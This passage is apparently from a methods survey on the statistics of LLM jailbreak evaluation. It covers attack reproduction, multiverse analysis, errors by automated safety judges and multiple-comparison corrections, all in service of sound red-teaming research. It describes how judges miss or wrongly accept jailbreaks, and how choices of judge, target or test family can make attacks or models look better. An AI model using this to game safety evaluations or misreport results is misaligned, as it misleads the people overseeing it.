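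Some of the gaps have identifiable causes. SATA-MLM, an attack that hides key words, rose from 68% to 88%. Fang and colleagues attribute the rise partly to stronger retries, so the extra 20 points may reflect the retries as much as the accuracy of the copy. The ISA attack fell from 72% to 56%, and the second pass could not close the gap because the attack's main logic already matched the original. The team suspects that details such as message formatting and default limits on response length caused the drop.

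Access to the original code made a larger difference. For five attacks, versions built from the paper alone averaged 66.5%, versions built from the paper and the code averaged 86.3%, and the papers reported 77.0%. The gain ranged from about 5 points for two attacks to 48.6 for GTA, a complicated attack that takes several turns of conversation. Researchers could therefore make GTA look weak by rebuilding it from the paper alone.

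The choice of implementer also affects an attack's score, so a rival's low score can reflect the skill of whoever implemented it. When Fang and colleagues replaced the planning agent's model, Gemini 3 Pro, with Kimi K2.5, GTA's ASR fell from 100% to 46%. With no planner, it was 94%. The ASR of PUZZLED, a simpler attack, changed by less than 3 points when the planner changed. Each figure seems to come from one implementation, so luck may explain some of the difference.

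The team then ran all 30 attacks on ten models with one judge. Using one judge removed differences in scoring, but the choice of target model could still affect the ranking. On GPT-4, attacks that learn from the target's responses averaged 71.5%, and attacks that sample many independent variants averaged 45.0%. On GPT-5.1 the order reversed, with 26.8% for the first group and 50.9% for the second. A paper that tested only one of these two models could make either group look better, depending on which model it used.

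### Reporting every reasonable combination

A researcher can report the results of many sets of choices instead of defending one. Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) proposed processing the raw data in every reasonable way and running the analysis on each version, in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*. They applied this to a psychological study of fertility, religiosity and political attitudes, and showed that relying on one version of the data could mislead.

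The results of Nguyen and colleagues cover three judges and three targets, so they can serve as a small multiverse analysis with nine combinations. Six of the eight attacks come first, alone or tied, in at least one combination, and only GCG and in-context examples never do. A researcher who could pick the judge and target after seeing the scores could therefore put any of those six first.

A full multiverse of the 7,776 combinations counted earlier would take a lot of compute, because changing the attack's settings or the system prompt requires new runs. The 216 combinations that use saved responses would take much less, and they still vary the judge, the choice that had the largest effects in this experiment. Publishing the responses would let other people add their own judges, although safety concerns may limit what researchers can release.

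The method's weakness is that someone has to decide which options are reasonable. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, warned that researchers had little guidance on this and rarely considered what happens if a supposedly arbitrary choice is not arbitrary. Of the judges in the nine combinations, the refusal-phrase judge is hard to defend as a measure of harmful help, because it counts a translation of the request back into English as harmful help. Removing that judge leaves four possible winners, and removing the classifier as well leaves two.

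Counting combinations can mislead for the same reason. PAIR beats persuasive prompts in six of the nine because it wins on every target under two judges and loses on every target under the third. Adding another judge that agreed with the third would make the count six to six without any new attacks.

Del Giudice and Gangestad separate options that are equivalent in principle, options that are not, and options whose equivalence is uncertain. Random seeds are equivalent, so it makes sense to average over them. Budgets of 1 and 50 attempts are not equivalent because they answer different questions, so their results belong in separate columns. Two language models with similar accuracy as judges may be an uncertain case, for which Del Giudice and Gangestad recommend treating the multiverse analysis as exploratory.

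Researchers who choose the options alone can still leave out inconvenient ones. *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses* (2025) suggests having a wider group of researchers propose and assess the options. For a red-teaming benchmark, that group could include the developers of rival attacks, who know which settings their methods need and have a reason to object to a poor implementation. Agreeing on the options before anyone sees the scores would also stop the results from influencing the list.

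## Errors made by automated judges

Nguyen and colleagues found that the choice of judge can reorder a whole table of attacks. Even a judge chosen in advance makes mistakes. Testing more objectives reduces sampling noise but not the judge's error rate, so a judge that wrongly accepts 5% of failed attacks will do so on 100 objectives or 100,000.

### How errors change a score

Let $a$ be an attack's true success rate. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes it catches, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes. Real successes make up a share $a$ of the objectives, and the judge counts TPR × $a$ of them. Failures make up the other $1-a$, and the judge adds FPR × $(1-a)$ of those. The expected score is therefore

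$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\times a + \text{FPR}\times(1-a).$$

If a judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 30%, an attack that never works scores 30% and one that always works scores 90%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that such a judge overstates true success rates below 75% and understates those above.

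If the judge has the same error rates on two targets, the expected gap between their scores is the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR. The gap shrinks, but the order stays right as long as the TPR is higher than the FPR. Different error rates can create a gap where none exists. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two targets both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. The first target nevertheless scores 46% on average and the second 60%. These figures imply a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first target, and 90% and 30% on the second:

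$$0.76\times0.5+0.16\times0.5=0.46, \qquad 0.90\times0.5+0.30\times0.5=0.60.$$

With 100 objectives per target, this false gap would be significant about half the time. With 1,000, the p-value would typically be below one in a billion, so the gap would remain significant after a correction for thousands of comparisons. Such corrections guard against chance differences, but the judge really does accept more responses from the second target, so more data makes the wrong conclusion look more certain.

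A judge's error rate can vary by subject. Timm and colleagues had red-teamers label 600 jailbreak attempts to check the evaluator behind FAR.AI's leaderboard. The evaluator wrongly accepted 2.3% of failed attempts and missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks. It missed 33% in biology and 11.4% in cyber. If those rates held for every attack, a jailbreak that truly worked on 90% of objectives would score about 60% in biology and 80% in cyber, and would pass the leaderboard's 75% threshold only in cyber. The leaderboard therefore probably undercounts universal jailbreaks, especially in biology. The labelers were not experts in these subjects, so their labels may also contain errors.

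### False positives over many attempts

A judge has more chances to err when an attack makes many attempts. If all $K$ attempts on an objective fail and the judge's errors are independent, the probability that it records at least one success is $1-(1-\text{FPR})^K$, by the earlier formula for repeated attempts. With an FPR of 2% and 50 attempts, that probability is about 64%. Keeping it below 5% would take an FPR of about 0.1%. An attack that makes many attempts can therefore outrank a better attack that makes only one.

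A judge's errors tend to be correlated across attempts at the same objective, because their causes persist. A judge that counts refusals as successful attacks when they mention bombs will probably err on most attempts at a bomb-making objective and on few attempts at other objectives. In the extreme case, a judge always errs on 2% of objectives and never on the rest, so 50 failed attempts per objective produce an apparent attack success rate (ASR) of 2%. If each attempt instead had an independent 2% chance of error, the apparent ASR would be about 64%. Most real cases probably fall between the two.

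The attack can also raise the judge's false positive rate (FPR). If it uses the judge's scores to guide its search, it will favor responses that score well, whether or not they are harmful. An FPR measured on ordinary responses will then underestimate the FPR on those the search selects.

False positives can outnumber real successes when successes are rare. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 works, and the judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%. Among 10,000 attempts, it will flag about 9 real successes and 200 failures.

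### Eight judges on the same responses

In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested eight judges on the same responses. They ran two attacks on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, using all 520 AdvBench objectives. The first author labeled the 1,040 responses to one of the attacks, GCG, and counted 48 successes, an ASR of 4.6%. The table combines the results for both models. Its last column applies the formula for independent errors to each judge's FPR.

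| Judge | Real successes caught (TPR) | Failures wrongly counted (FPR) | ASR | Apparent success after 50 failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 85% | 2.7% | 6.5% | 75% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 64% |
| HarmBench classifier | 56% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 26% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 27% | 4.5% | 5.6% | 90% |
| GPT-4o, 1–5 scale, no criteria | 67% | 1.6% | 4.6% | 56% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 79% | 1.2% | 4.8% | 46% |
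| GPT-4o, 0–10 scale, with criteria | 85% | 2.4% | 6.3% | 71% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 81% | 0.8% | 4.5% | 33% |

GPT-4o with the 1–5 scale matched the human ASR exactly, but only because it missed 16 successes and counted 16 failures as successes. Raising the cutoff for success from 3 to the maximum score of 5 would have lowered its ASR from 4.6% to 1.3%.

The eight judges unanimously rejected 918 of the responses and unanimously accepted 10. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 human-labeled successes. Each judge's agreement with the human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement), ranged from 0.21 for OpenAI Moderation to 0.81 for the yes-or-no prompt with criteria.

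The judges also ranked the models' safety differently. By the human labels, GCG succeeded on 4.2% of objectives against Llama 2 and 5.0% against Llama 3, a difference that chance could easily explain. The HarmBench classifier put the rates at 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3. It caught 17 of the 22 successes on Llama 2 but only 10 of the 26 on Llama 3, mostly because it missed successes that involved misinformation. OpenAI Moderation gave the opposite order, with 3.5% for Llama 2 and 7.7% for Llama 3, after flagging dozens of Llama 3's refusals. The difference under OpenAI Moderation remained significant (p = 0.03) after a correction for multiple tests, although the human labels showed almost no difference.

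Larger differences were much more consistent across judges. The second attack, which disables a model's internal refusal mechanism, scored at least 58 points higher than GCG on both models under every judge.

Some of these "errors" are disagreements about what counts as harm. Under the labeling rule, instructions for a weapon counted as harmful even if they might not work, but fake news counted only if it could plausibly cause harm. A different rule would change the results in the table, and a different annotator might too. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own.

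### When the first judge has already been fooled

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse accuracy. An automated judge had flagged 6,642 responses from four open models under five attacks as harmful, but human labelers agreed on only 1,437 of them, or 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.) Four other judges then scored a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. The paper gives their average accuracy as 53% in one place and 57% in another, while guessing would give 50%.

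The title overstates the result, because people labeled only responses that had already passed one judge. This left out the plain refusals that judges usually recognize. The study mainly shows that a second judge is poor at catching the first one's false positives. This is consistent with the low false positive rates Wan and colleagues found. In their data, Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged only 2% of failures, but these errors made up 20 of the 65 responses it flagged.

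Correcting for judge errors changed the ranking of attacks on one small model, Gemma 3 1B. Best-of-N had the highest raw attack success rate (ASR) but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that were actually harmful. This correction accounts for false positives but not for successes the judge missed. It may also lower Best-of-N's ASR too much, since an objective with several flagged responses has several chances of including a real success.

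### Human labels for each attack and target

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each combination of target and attack. Estimating a false positive rate of 2% to within one percentage point takes about 750 labeled failures per combination, or 75,000 for 10 attacks on 10 targets. Maple and colleagues calibrated the judges for the MLCommons benchmark on 859 labeled responses, covering 10 attacks and 12 systems. They had about seven responses per combination, which is far too few to detect a difference in error rates.

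Researchers can save effort by reading only the responses that at least one of several judges flags. In Wan and colleagues' data, they would have read 122 responses instead of 1,040 and found at least 45 of the 48 successes, since Llama Guard 3 alone missed three. Researchers could then read a random sample of the unflagged responses to estimate how many successes all the judges miss.

Human labels also contain errors. If researchers treat them as the truth, the resulting TPR and FPR measure agreement with the annotator, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out. Maple and colleagues had nine people label the first 40 responses, but only one person labeled each of the rest.

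### Correcting the score

Once researchers have estimated the TPR and FPR, they can solve the formula for the true rate:

$$\hat{a} = \frac{\text{ASR}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978. In the earlier example, it turns both 46% and 60% back into 50%. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance for $n$ judged objectives, $m_0$ labeled failures and $m_1$ labeled successes:

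$$\frac{\dfrac{\text{ASR}(1-\text{ASR})}{n} + (1-\hat{a})^2\,\dfrac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{m_0} + \hat{a}^2\,\dfrac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{m_1}}{(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})^2}$$

Suppose the target that scored 60% was tested on 500 objectives, with 100 labels of each kind. The uncorrected 95% interval runs from about 56% to 64% and excludes the true rate of 50%. The corrected interval runs from about 39% to 61%. Even with unlimited objectives, it would extend 9 points on either side of the estimate, because the judge's error rates would still be uncertain.

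With a fixed number of human labels, researchers can sometimes estimate an attack's success rate more precisely from a labeled random sample of its responses alone than by using the labels to estimate a judge's errors. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge that is equally accurate on successes and failures has to be right more than 85% of the time for using it to be more precise when the true success rate is 50%, and about 93% of the time when the true rate is 10%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena data was good enough.

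The correction also works poorly for very safe models. If the measured attack success rate is 1.5% and the judge's false positive rate is 2%, the corrected estimate is negative. The judge flags few responses in such cases, so people can read every flagged response.

Correcting one target's results with another target's error rates can widen a false gap between them. If researchers used the first target's rates to correct the second target's 60%, they would get (0.60 − 0.16)/0.60, or about 73%, and the false gap would grow from 14 points to 23. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case on biology questions, where shared error rates reversed the sign of the difference between two models and gave high apparent confidence in the wrong answer. Researchers need labels for each model to check whether sharing is safe, so sharing saves much less labeling.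 Fiedler's data measure correctness rather than harm, but the same algebra applies to attacks.

### Panels of judges

A panel can reduce false positives by requiring several judges to agree. If five judges each had an FPR of 10% and made independent errors, at least four of them would wrongly accept the same failed attack about 0.05% of the time. Requiring four votes also misses more real successes. If each judge had a TPR of 80%, at least four would agree on only 74% of them.

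*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested attacks on three Anthropic models. An automated scorer flagged possible successes, and five judges from different companies then reviewed them. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of the five judges agreed. GPT-6 Astra Pro rated 66.5% of the flagged responses harmful, while Gemini 3.8 Flash rated only 20.0% harmful. An earlier version of the study used three judges, one of which accepted at least 99% of the responses it reviewed.

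The table shows the ASR for each possible voting rule, on the two attacks that all three models faced.

| Model | 1 vote required | 2 votes | 3 votes | 4 votes | 5 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 4.45% | 4.13% | 3.53% | 2.72% | 0.82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 10.39% | 9.91% | 8.68% | 5.76% | 1.37% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.91% | 9.75% | 9.35% | 8.19% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 had the lowest ASR under every rule, which is good evidence that its lead does not depend on how strict the panel is. The other two models swap places between the two-vote and three-vote rules. Franco argues that using the same panel for every model preserves the differences in ASR between them. That holds only if the panel's error rates are the same for every model, and no one has checked those rates against human labels at scale. The panel also can't recover successful attacks that the first scorer missed.

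The independence assumption is doubtful too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often judges make the same mistakes when choosing the better of two responses. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average correlation of 0.60. The three together provide as much information as about 1.4 independent judges, by the formula for clustered objectives given earlier. Their majority vote was right 68% of the time, while individually they averaged 71%. Adding weaker open models, whose errors were less similar, made the panel more accurate.

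Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar limit on language-inference questions, where the best single judge did about as well as, or better than, a panel of nine. Neither study tested jailbreak scoring, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges were sometimes almost unanimous and wrong about attacked responses.

### Choosing a judge after seeing the scores

When several judges are available, a researcher can pick the one that gives the preferred result. Using the same GCG responses, one paper could report the HarmBench classifier's scores and call Llama 3 safer, while another could report OpenAI Moderation's and call it less safe. Researchers can choose the prompt, the cutoff and the number of votes in the same way. Each judge's verdicts could be defensible, but the reported p-value would not account for the other judges and settings that could have been used.

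In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how much social scientists can change their results by choosing the language model and prompt they use to label text. They tested 18 models with several prompts on 37 labeling tasks. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant result. For 68.3% of the real differences, at least one combination produced a significant result in the wrong direction. They recommend fixing the model and prompt in advance and reporting every combination tried.

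Choosing the judge that agrees best with human labels is much more defensible, but the winner's curse then inflates its measured accuracy unless researchers measure it on a second labeled set. Maple and colleagues used their 859 labeled responses to compare candidate judges, refine the attacks and select the final ensemble, so accuracy measured on those responses would probably be too high.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes a benchmark of the 41 objectives, out of 100, on which judges were most accurate, and reports an average accuracy of 70% on them. Judges may have done better on these 41 partly by luck, because the same labels were used to select the objectives and to measure accuracy. The smaller benchmark also leaves out the harms that judges find hardest to recognize, so an attack's success rate on it may differ from its success rate on the original 100 even if every verdict is correct.

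## Correcting for many comparisons

Even with a perfect judge, a study that tests enough attacks will probably report some false wins. Suppose 20 attacks are all exactly as good as a baseline, such as sending the unmodified request, and a researcher tests each one against it at the 0.05 level. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one significant difference is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

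Correction procedures reduce this risk by requiring smaller p-values. They apply to a family of tests, the set of comparisons over which the researcher wants to limit errors. Let $V$ be the number of false positives in the family and $R$ the number of significant results. The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability of at least one false positive, and the false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false positives among the significant results:

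$$\text{FWER} = P(V \ge 1), \qquad \text{FDR} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{V}{R}\right],$$

where $V/R$ counts as 0 if nothing is significant. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed the second measure because many studies can tolerate a few errors if these are a small share of the findings. A study that declares 40 wins, 2 of them false, has failed by the FWER standard, although 95% of its wins are real.

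If no attack differs from the baseline, every significant result is false and the FDR equals the FWER. Otherwise the FDR is no larger than the FWER, so a procedure that controls the FWER also controls the FDR. Both rates describe what happens over many repetitions of a study, so an FDR of 5% does not guarantee that at most 5% of the wins in a particular table are false.

### Four procedures

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, $m$. With 20 tests, a p-value has to be at most 0.05/20 = 0.0025 to count as significant. The probability that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their probabilities, so the FWER is at most 20 × 0.0025 = 5%, however the tests depend on each other.

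Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, found a way to detect more real differences with the same guarantee:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, the next with $0.05/(m-2)$, and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. Only the results before it are significant.

To see why this works, suppose $m_0$ of the null hypotheses are true. By the Bonferroni argument, there is at least a 95% chance that all of their p-values are above $0.05/m_0$. In that case, the procedure stops without a false positive, because it reaches the first true null hypothesis no later than step $m - m_0 + 1$, when the threshold is at most $0.05/m_0$.

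Holm's thresholds are never lower than Bonferroni's, so Holm's procedure never detects fewer effects. In Holm's example of ten tests, four effects are absent, four are very large and two are moderate. The chance of detecting both moderate effects is 43.9% with Bonferroni and 56.5% with Holm. Holm's confidence intervals are still as wide as Bonferroni's.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the FDR at a chosen level, here 5%:

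1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the $i$-th smallest with $0.05 \times i/m$.
3. Find the largest $i$ whose p-value is at or below its threshold. That result and all those with smaller p-values are significant, even any that missed their own thresholds.

Benjamini and Hochberg also describe their procedure as choosing the most lenient cutoff that keeps the estimated share of false positives among the passing results at or below 5%. With a cutoff of $t$ for each of the $m$ tests, the expected number of false positives is at most $tm$, so if $r$ results pass, $tm/r$ is a cautious estimate of that share. In one of their simulations, with 32 real effects of various sizes, Bonferroni detected 42% of the effects and their procedure detected 65%.

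Their proof assumed independent tests. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency*, showed that dividing every threshold by

$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{m}$$

controls the FDR under any form of dependence. This divisor is 2.7 for 8 tests, 5.2 for 100 and 9.7 for 9,000. The threshold for the smallest p-value is then stricter than Bonferroni's, so researchers who expect only a few real differences will usually do better with Holm, which also allows any dependence.

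### A worked example

All four procedures can be applied to the results that Nguyen and colleagues published for Vicuna 7B, with a language model as judge. Unmodified requests succeeded on 12 of the 50 objectives. The p-values below come from two-sided tests comparing each attack with that baseline. The tests treat the attack and baseline results as separate samples because the paper gives only totals.

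| Attack | Successes out of 50 | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold | Benjamini–Yekutieli threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive prompts | 50 | below 0.00001 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 | 0.0023 |
| AutoDAN | 32 | 0.00006 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 | 0.0046 |
| Rewriting | 32 | 0.00006 | 0.0083 | 0.0188 | 0.0069 |
| Translation into low-resource languages | 3 | 0.012 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 | 0.0092 |
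| In-context examples | 22 | 0.035 | 0.0125 | 0.0313 | 0.0115 |
| PAIR | 17 | 0.27 | 0.0167 | 0.0375 | 0.0138 |
| GCG | 17 | 0.27 | 0.0250 | 0.0438 | 0.0161 |
| DeepInception | 16 | 0.37 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | 0.0184 |

Five results have p-values below 0.05 without correction. Holm keeps the three with the smallest p-values and stops at the translation attack, whose p-value of 0.012 is just above the threshold of 0.0100 for that step. Bonferroni, with a threshold of 0.0063 for every test, keeps the same three, and so does Benjamini–Yekutieli. Benjamini–Hochberg also keeps the translation attack, which is significantly worse than the baseline, so a reader who counted significant results as successful attacks would wrongly include it.

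In-context examples narrowly fail the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. A cutoff that included them would give an estimated false share of 8 × 0.035/5, or about 5.6%. But a researcher interested only in improvements could use one-sided tests, which would halve the p-value for in-context examples to 0.017 and raise the translation attack's to 0.99. Benjamini–Hochberg would still keep four attacks, but the translation attack would drop out and in-context examples would take fourth place. Researchers therefore need to choose between one-sided and two-sided tests before seeing the results.

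All the attacks ran on the same 50 objectives, so paired tests would be better. The exact McNemar test would leave three to five significant results under either Holm or Benjamini–Hochberg, depending on how much each attack's successes overlap with the baseline's.

These results can't be used to judge the attacks, because some attacks had more attempts than others and the p-values can't separate the effect of an attack from the effect of the extra attempts.

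### How many significant wins are false

Suppose researchers test 100 new attacks against a baseline, 80 of them are no better than it, and the tests have 30% power to detect the advantage of the other 20. One-sided tests at the 0.05 level will on average produce 80 × 0.05 = 4 false wins and 20 × 0.30 = 6 real ones, so about 4 of the 10 significant wins will be false. In general, if a share $\pi_0$ of the attacks is no better than the baseline and the significance level is $\alpha$,

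$$\text{share of wins that are false} \approx \frac{\pi_0\,\alpha}{\pi_0\,\alpha + (1-\pi_0)\times\text{power}}.$$

The table gives this share for other values.

| Attacks no better than the baseline | 10% power | 30% power | 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 14% | 6% |
| 80% | 67% | 40% | 20% |
| 95% | 90% | 76% | 54% |

A significance level of 5% is therefore compatible with almost any share of false wins. Two-sided tests would lower these figures somewhat, because half of the false positives would favor the baseline. In the original example, about 2 of 8 wins would be false if the power stayed at 30%.

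Nobody knows the true share of useless attacks, but a reader can calculate a rough upper limit on the share of significant results that are false positives. Benjamini and Hochberg discuss a ratio proposed by Sorić in 1989, the expected number of false positives divided by the number of significant results. The expected number can't exceed the number of tests times the significance level. In the earlier example of a modest leaderboard, 9,000 comparisons at the 0.05 level would produce at most 450 expected false positives. If 900 of the comparisons were significant, up to about half of those results could be false.

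Correction would remove most of the false wins among the 100 attacks, but also most of the real ones, so weak studies also need more data. If the tests are independent and the 20 better attacks all have the same advantage, Benjamini–Hochberg would yield no wins about two thirds of the time. With about five times as many objectives, the power of a single uncorrected test would rise to 80%, and Benjamini–Hochberg would detect about 9 of the 20 real advantages, with fewer than one false win on average.

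### Headline winners and screening

Benjamini and Hochberg recommend controlling the FWER when a single error is likely to make the overall conclusion wrong. Their example is choosing one new treatment from several that beat the standard one. Readers of a paper that announces one winning attack will act on that claim alone, so the same reasoning applies and Holm's procedure is the natural choice.

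The FDR is a better fit when the aim is to find candidates for further testing. A team that screens 1,000 attack variants can tolerate some false leads, since it will retest the promising variants on new objectives. Benjamini and Yekutieli note that the acceptable FDR in screening may be higher than the usual 5%. At 20%, a list of 50 promising variants would typically include up to 10 false leads, each requiring an unnecessary retest.

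*LLM GerryMandering* (2026), an audit of language models, tested both kinds of correction on data with planted effects. Holm flagged almost the same effects as Bonferroni. Benjamini–Hochberg found more of the planted effects, but a much larger share of its flags were wrong. The extra false flags may be acceptable in a list of results to follow up, but not in an accusation against a particular model.

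To claim that an attack chosen before seeing any results beats all nine of its rivals, a researcher must show that it beats each one in a test at the 0.05 level. No correction is necessary, because the claim fails if any one of the nine tests does. If the researcher instead picks the leading attack after seeing the results, applying Holm's correction to all 45 pairs of attacks is a safe option.

### Choosing the family

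Corrected results depend on which tests the researcher groups together. Benjamini and Yekutieli give the example of a disputed 1979 study of children exposed to low levels of lead, which measured 35 outcomes divided into three groups. Controlling the FWER within each group left six significant outcomes, while controlling it across all 35 left two. With Benjamini–Hochberg, nine outcomes were significant either way. FWER thresholds shrink as the number of tests grows, whereas Benjamini–Hochberg thresholds depend on the proportion of small p-values.

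The second behavior can be a weakness. In the Vicuna example, dropping the three clear winners from the family would leave no significant results under Benjamini–Hochberg, not even for the translation attack. Adding two more attacks that obviously work would make in-context examples significant, although their own data would be unchanged. A researcher could therefore try to make a borderline attack significant by adding such attacks to the family. A larger family does not always change the decisions. Correcting across all 24 of the same judge's comparisons, which cover the three models that Nguyen and colleagues tested, leaves the Vicuna decisions unchanged under both Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg.

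A sensible family includes every test that could have supported the claim. If a paper says that an attack "works on at least one frontier model", the family is the tests on all the frontier models. If it makes separate claims about GPT and Gemini, separate families are easier to defend. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) groups its tests by the claims they support.

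Published red-teaming studies sometimes use much narrower families. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026), a study of image-based attacks, applies Holm to three paired comparisons at a time, separately for each experiment, target and dataset. The strictest threshold is then 0.017, but it would be 0.0017 if the correction covered all of the roughly thirty tests in the paper. The paper describes its narrower choice as "generous" and reports the uncorrected p-values for borderline results, so readers can apply the stricter standard themselves.

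Separate families are less risky under FDR control. Benjamini and Yekutieli point out that controlling the FDR within each family also controls it overall, provided that the families are large and none consists only of true null hypotheses. A leaderboard can easily break the second condition. If no attack has any effect on 50 well-defended targets, and each target is its own family with the FDR controlled at 5%, on average 2.5 targets will still show at least one false discovery.

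*Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), a study of bias in language models, corrected its word-level tests within each comparison but not across nine subject areas. It therefore treats patterns across areas as descriptive and recommends hierarchical false discovery rate (FDR) control for future work. This method tests whole groups first, then the individual hypotheses within the groups that pass.

### Dependence between tests

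Comparisons on a leaderboard are rarely independent. If 20 attacks share one baseline and the baseline happens to do badly, all 20 will look better than they are. The test statistics for any two attacks then have a correlation of about 0.5, if all the scores, including the baseline's, have the same variance and the same pairwise correlation. If the attacks are in fact only as good as the baseline, the chance of at least one false positive is about 42%, compared with 64% for independent comparisons. The average number of false positives is still one, so they occur in fewer studies but more often in clusters. Several wins over one baseline are therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent wins.

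Benjamini and Yekutieli proved that the ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the FDR under a common form of positive dependence. Their proof covers one-sided comparisons of several treatments with a single control, if the measurements are normally distributed. Success rates are approximately normal when the benchmark is large and the rates are not close to 0% or 100%, so it is reasonable to use the procedure when comparing many attacks with one baseline in this way.

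The proof for Benjamini–Hochberg does not cover comparisons between every pair of attacks. If attack B gets a lucky score, the difference A − B falls and B − C rises. Simulations suggested that the procedure works for pairwise comparisons too, but in 2001 this was still an open question. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure is guaranteed to control the false discovery rate in such cases, but it has much lower power.

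Resampling can take advantage of the dependence instead of just tolerating it. For a leaderboard, one version works as follows:

1. Draw a new sample of objectives at random with replacement, keeping all the attacks' verdicts on each objective together.
2. For each attack, calculate how far its lead over the baseline in the new sample is from its original lead, in standard errors.
3. Record the largest of these distances.
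4. Repeat thousands of times, and use the value that only 5% of the recorded distances exceed as the cutoff for every attack.

Because the verdicts stay together, the cutoff reflects the actual correlations. It may be only slightly lower than Bonferroni's. With 20 attacks, one baseline and correlations of 0.5, it would be about 2.91 standard errors, compared with 3.02 for Bonferroni. The reduction is larger for near-copies of one attack, since 20 almost identical variants are little more likely to produce a false positive than one.

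Benjamini and Yekutieli recount an example from Westfall and Young, who developed resampling methods of this kind. In an experiment on mice with six treatments and one control, resampling found three significant differences at an FWER of 5%, and Benjamini–Hochberg found four. Holm's procedure, applied to the same p-values, also finds three.

### Leaderboards that keep growing

All of these procedures assume that the researcher has every p-value at once. On a public leaderboard, people submit new attacks for years, and each one can change which earlier results are significant. If 12 useless attacks with large p-values were added to the Vicuna example, the Benjamini–Hochberg threshold for the fourth-smallest p-value would fall from 0.025 to 0.010, and the translation attack's result would no longer be significant.

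Online FDR control avoids this by giving each new test a threshold that depends only on earlier results. One of the simplest rules, called LOND, starts with a series of numbers $\beta_1, \beta_2, \dots$ that add up to 0.05. If $D_{i-1}$ is the number of discoveries before test $i$, the threshold is

$$\alpha_i = \beta_i\,(D_{i-1} + 1).$$

Each discovery makes later thresholds more lenient. The rule works because a false positive at test $i$ is one of at least $D_{i-1}+1$ discoveries, so it contributes at most $1/(D_{i-1}+1)$ to the false share. Its probability is at most $\beta_i(D_{i-1}+1)$, so its expected contribution is at most $\beta_i$, and these expected contributions sum to at most 0.05.

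Late entries can face very strict thresholds. With $\beta_i = 0.0304/i^2$, the hundredth attack would need a p-value of about 0.00006 or less, even after 20 discoveries. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, a p-value of 0.0105 would be enough if the attack became the twenty-first discovery among 100 tests. A series that shrinks more slowly would loosen the thresholds for late entries but tighten them for early ones.

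The argument also requires each new p-value to be valid whatever the earlier results were. This condition fails if developers use the scores on a fixed set of objectives to design their next attack to do well on the same set. Fresh objectives for each entry would solve this, but few leaderboards supply them.

### Corrections in recent studies

Many machine-learning papers don't correct for multiple testing. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviewed 71 studies connected with SMOTE, a technique for training on data in which one category is rare. Only 27 used a corrected procedure, while 19 reported no test and another 19 ran pairwise tests without correction. The studies in this last group compared their method with a median of six competitors, and six independent tests at the 0.05 level have a 26% chance of at least one false positive.

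Practice in red teaming varies too. Wan and colleagues applied the Holm correction to their comparisons of attacks and models. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defenses, did not adjust for the 30 cells in one of its main tables. It discloses this and presents the cells it highlights as descriptive, which is reasonable provided that readers don't treat each one as a confirmed effect.

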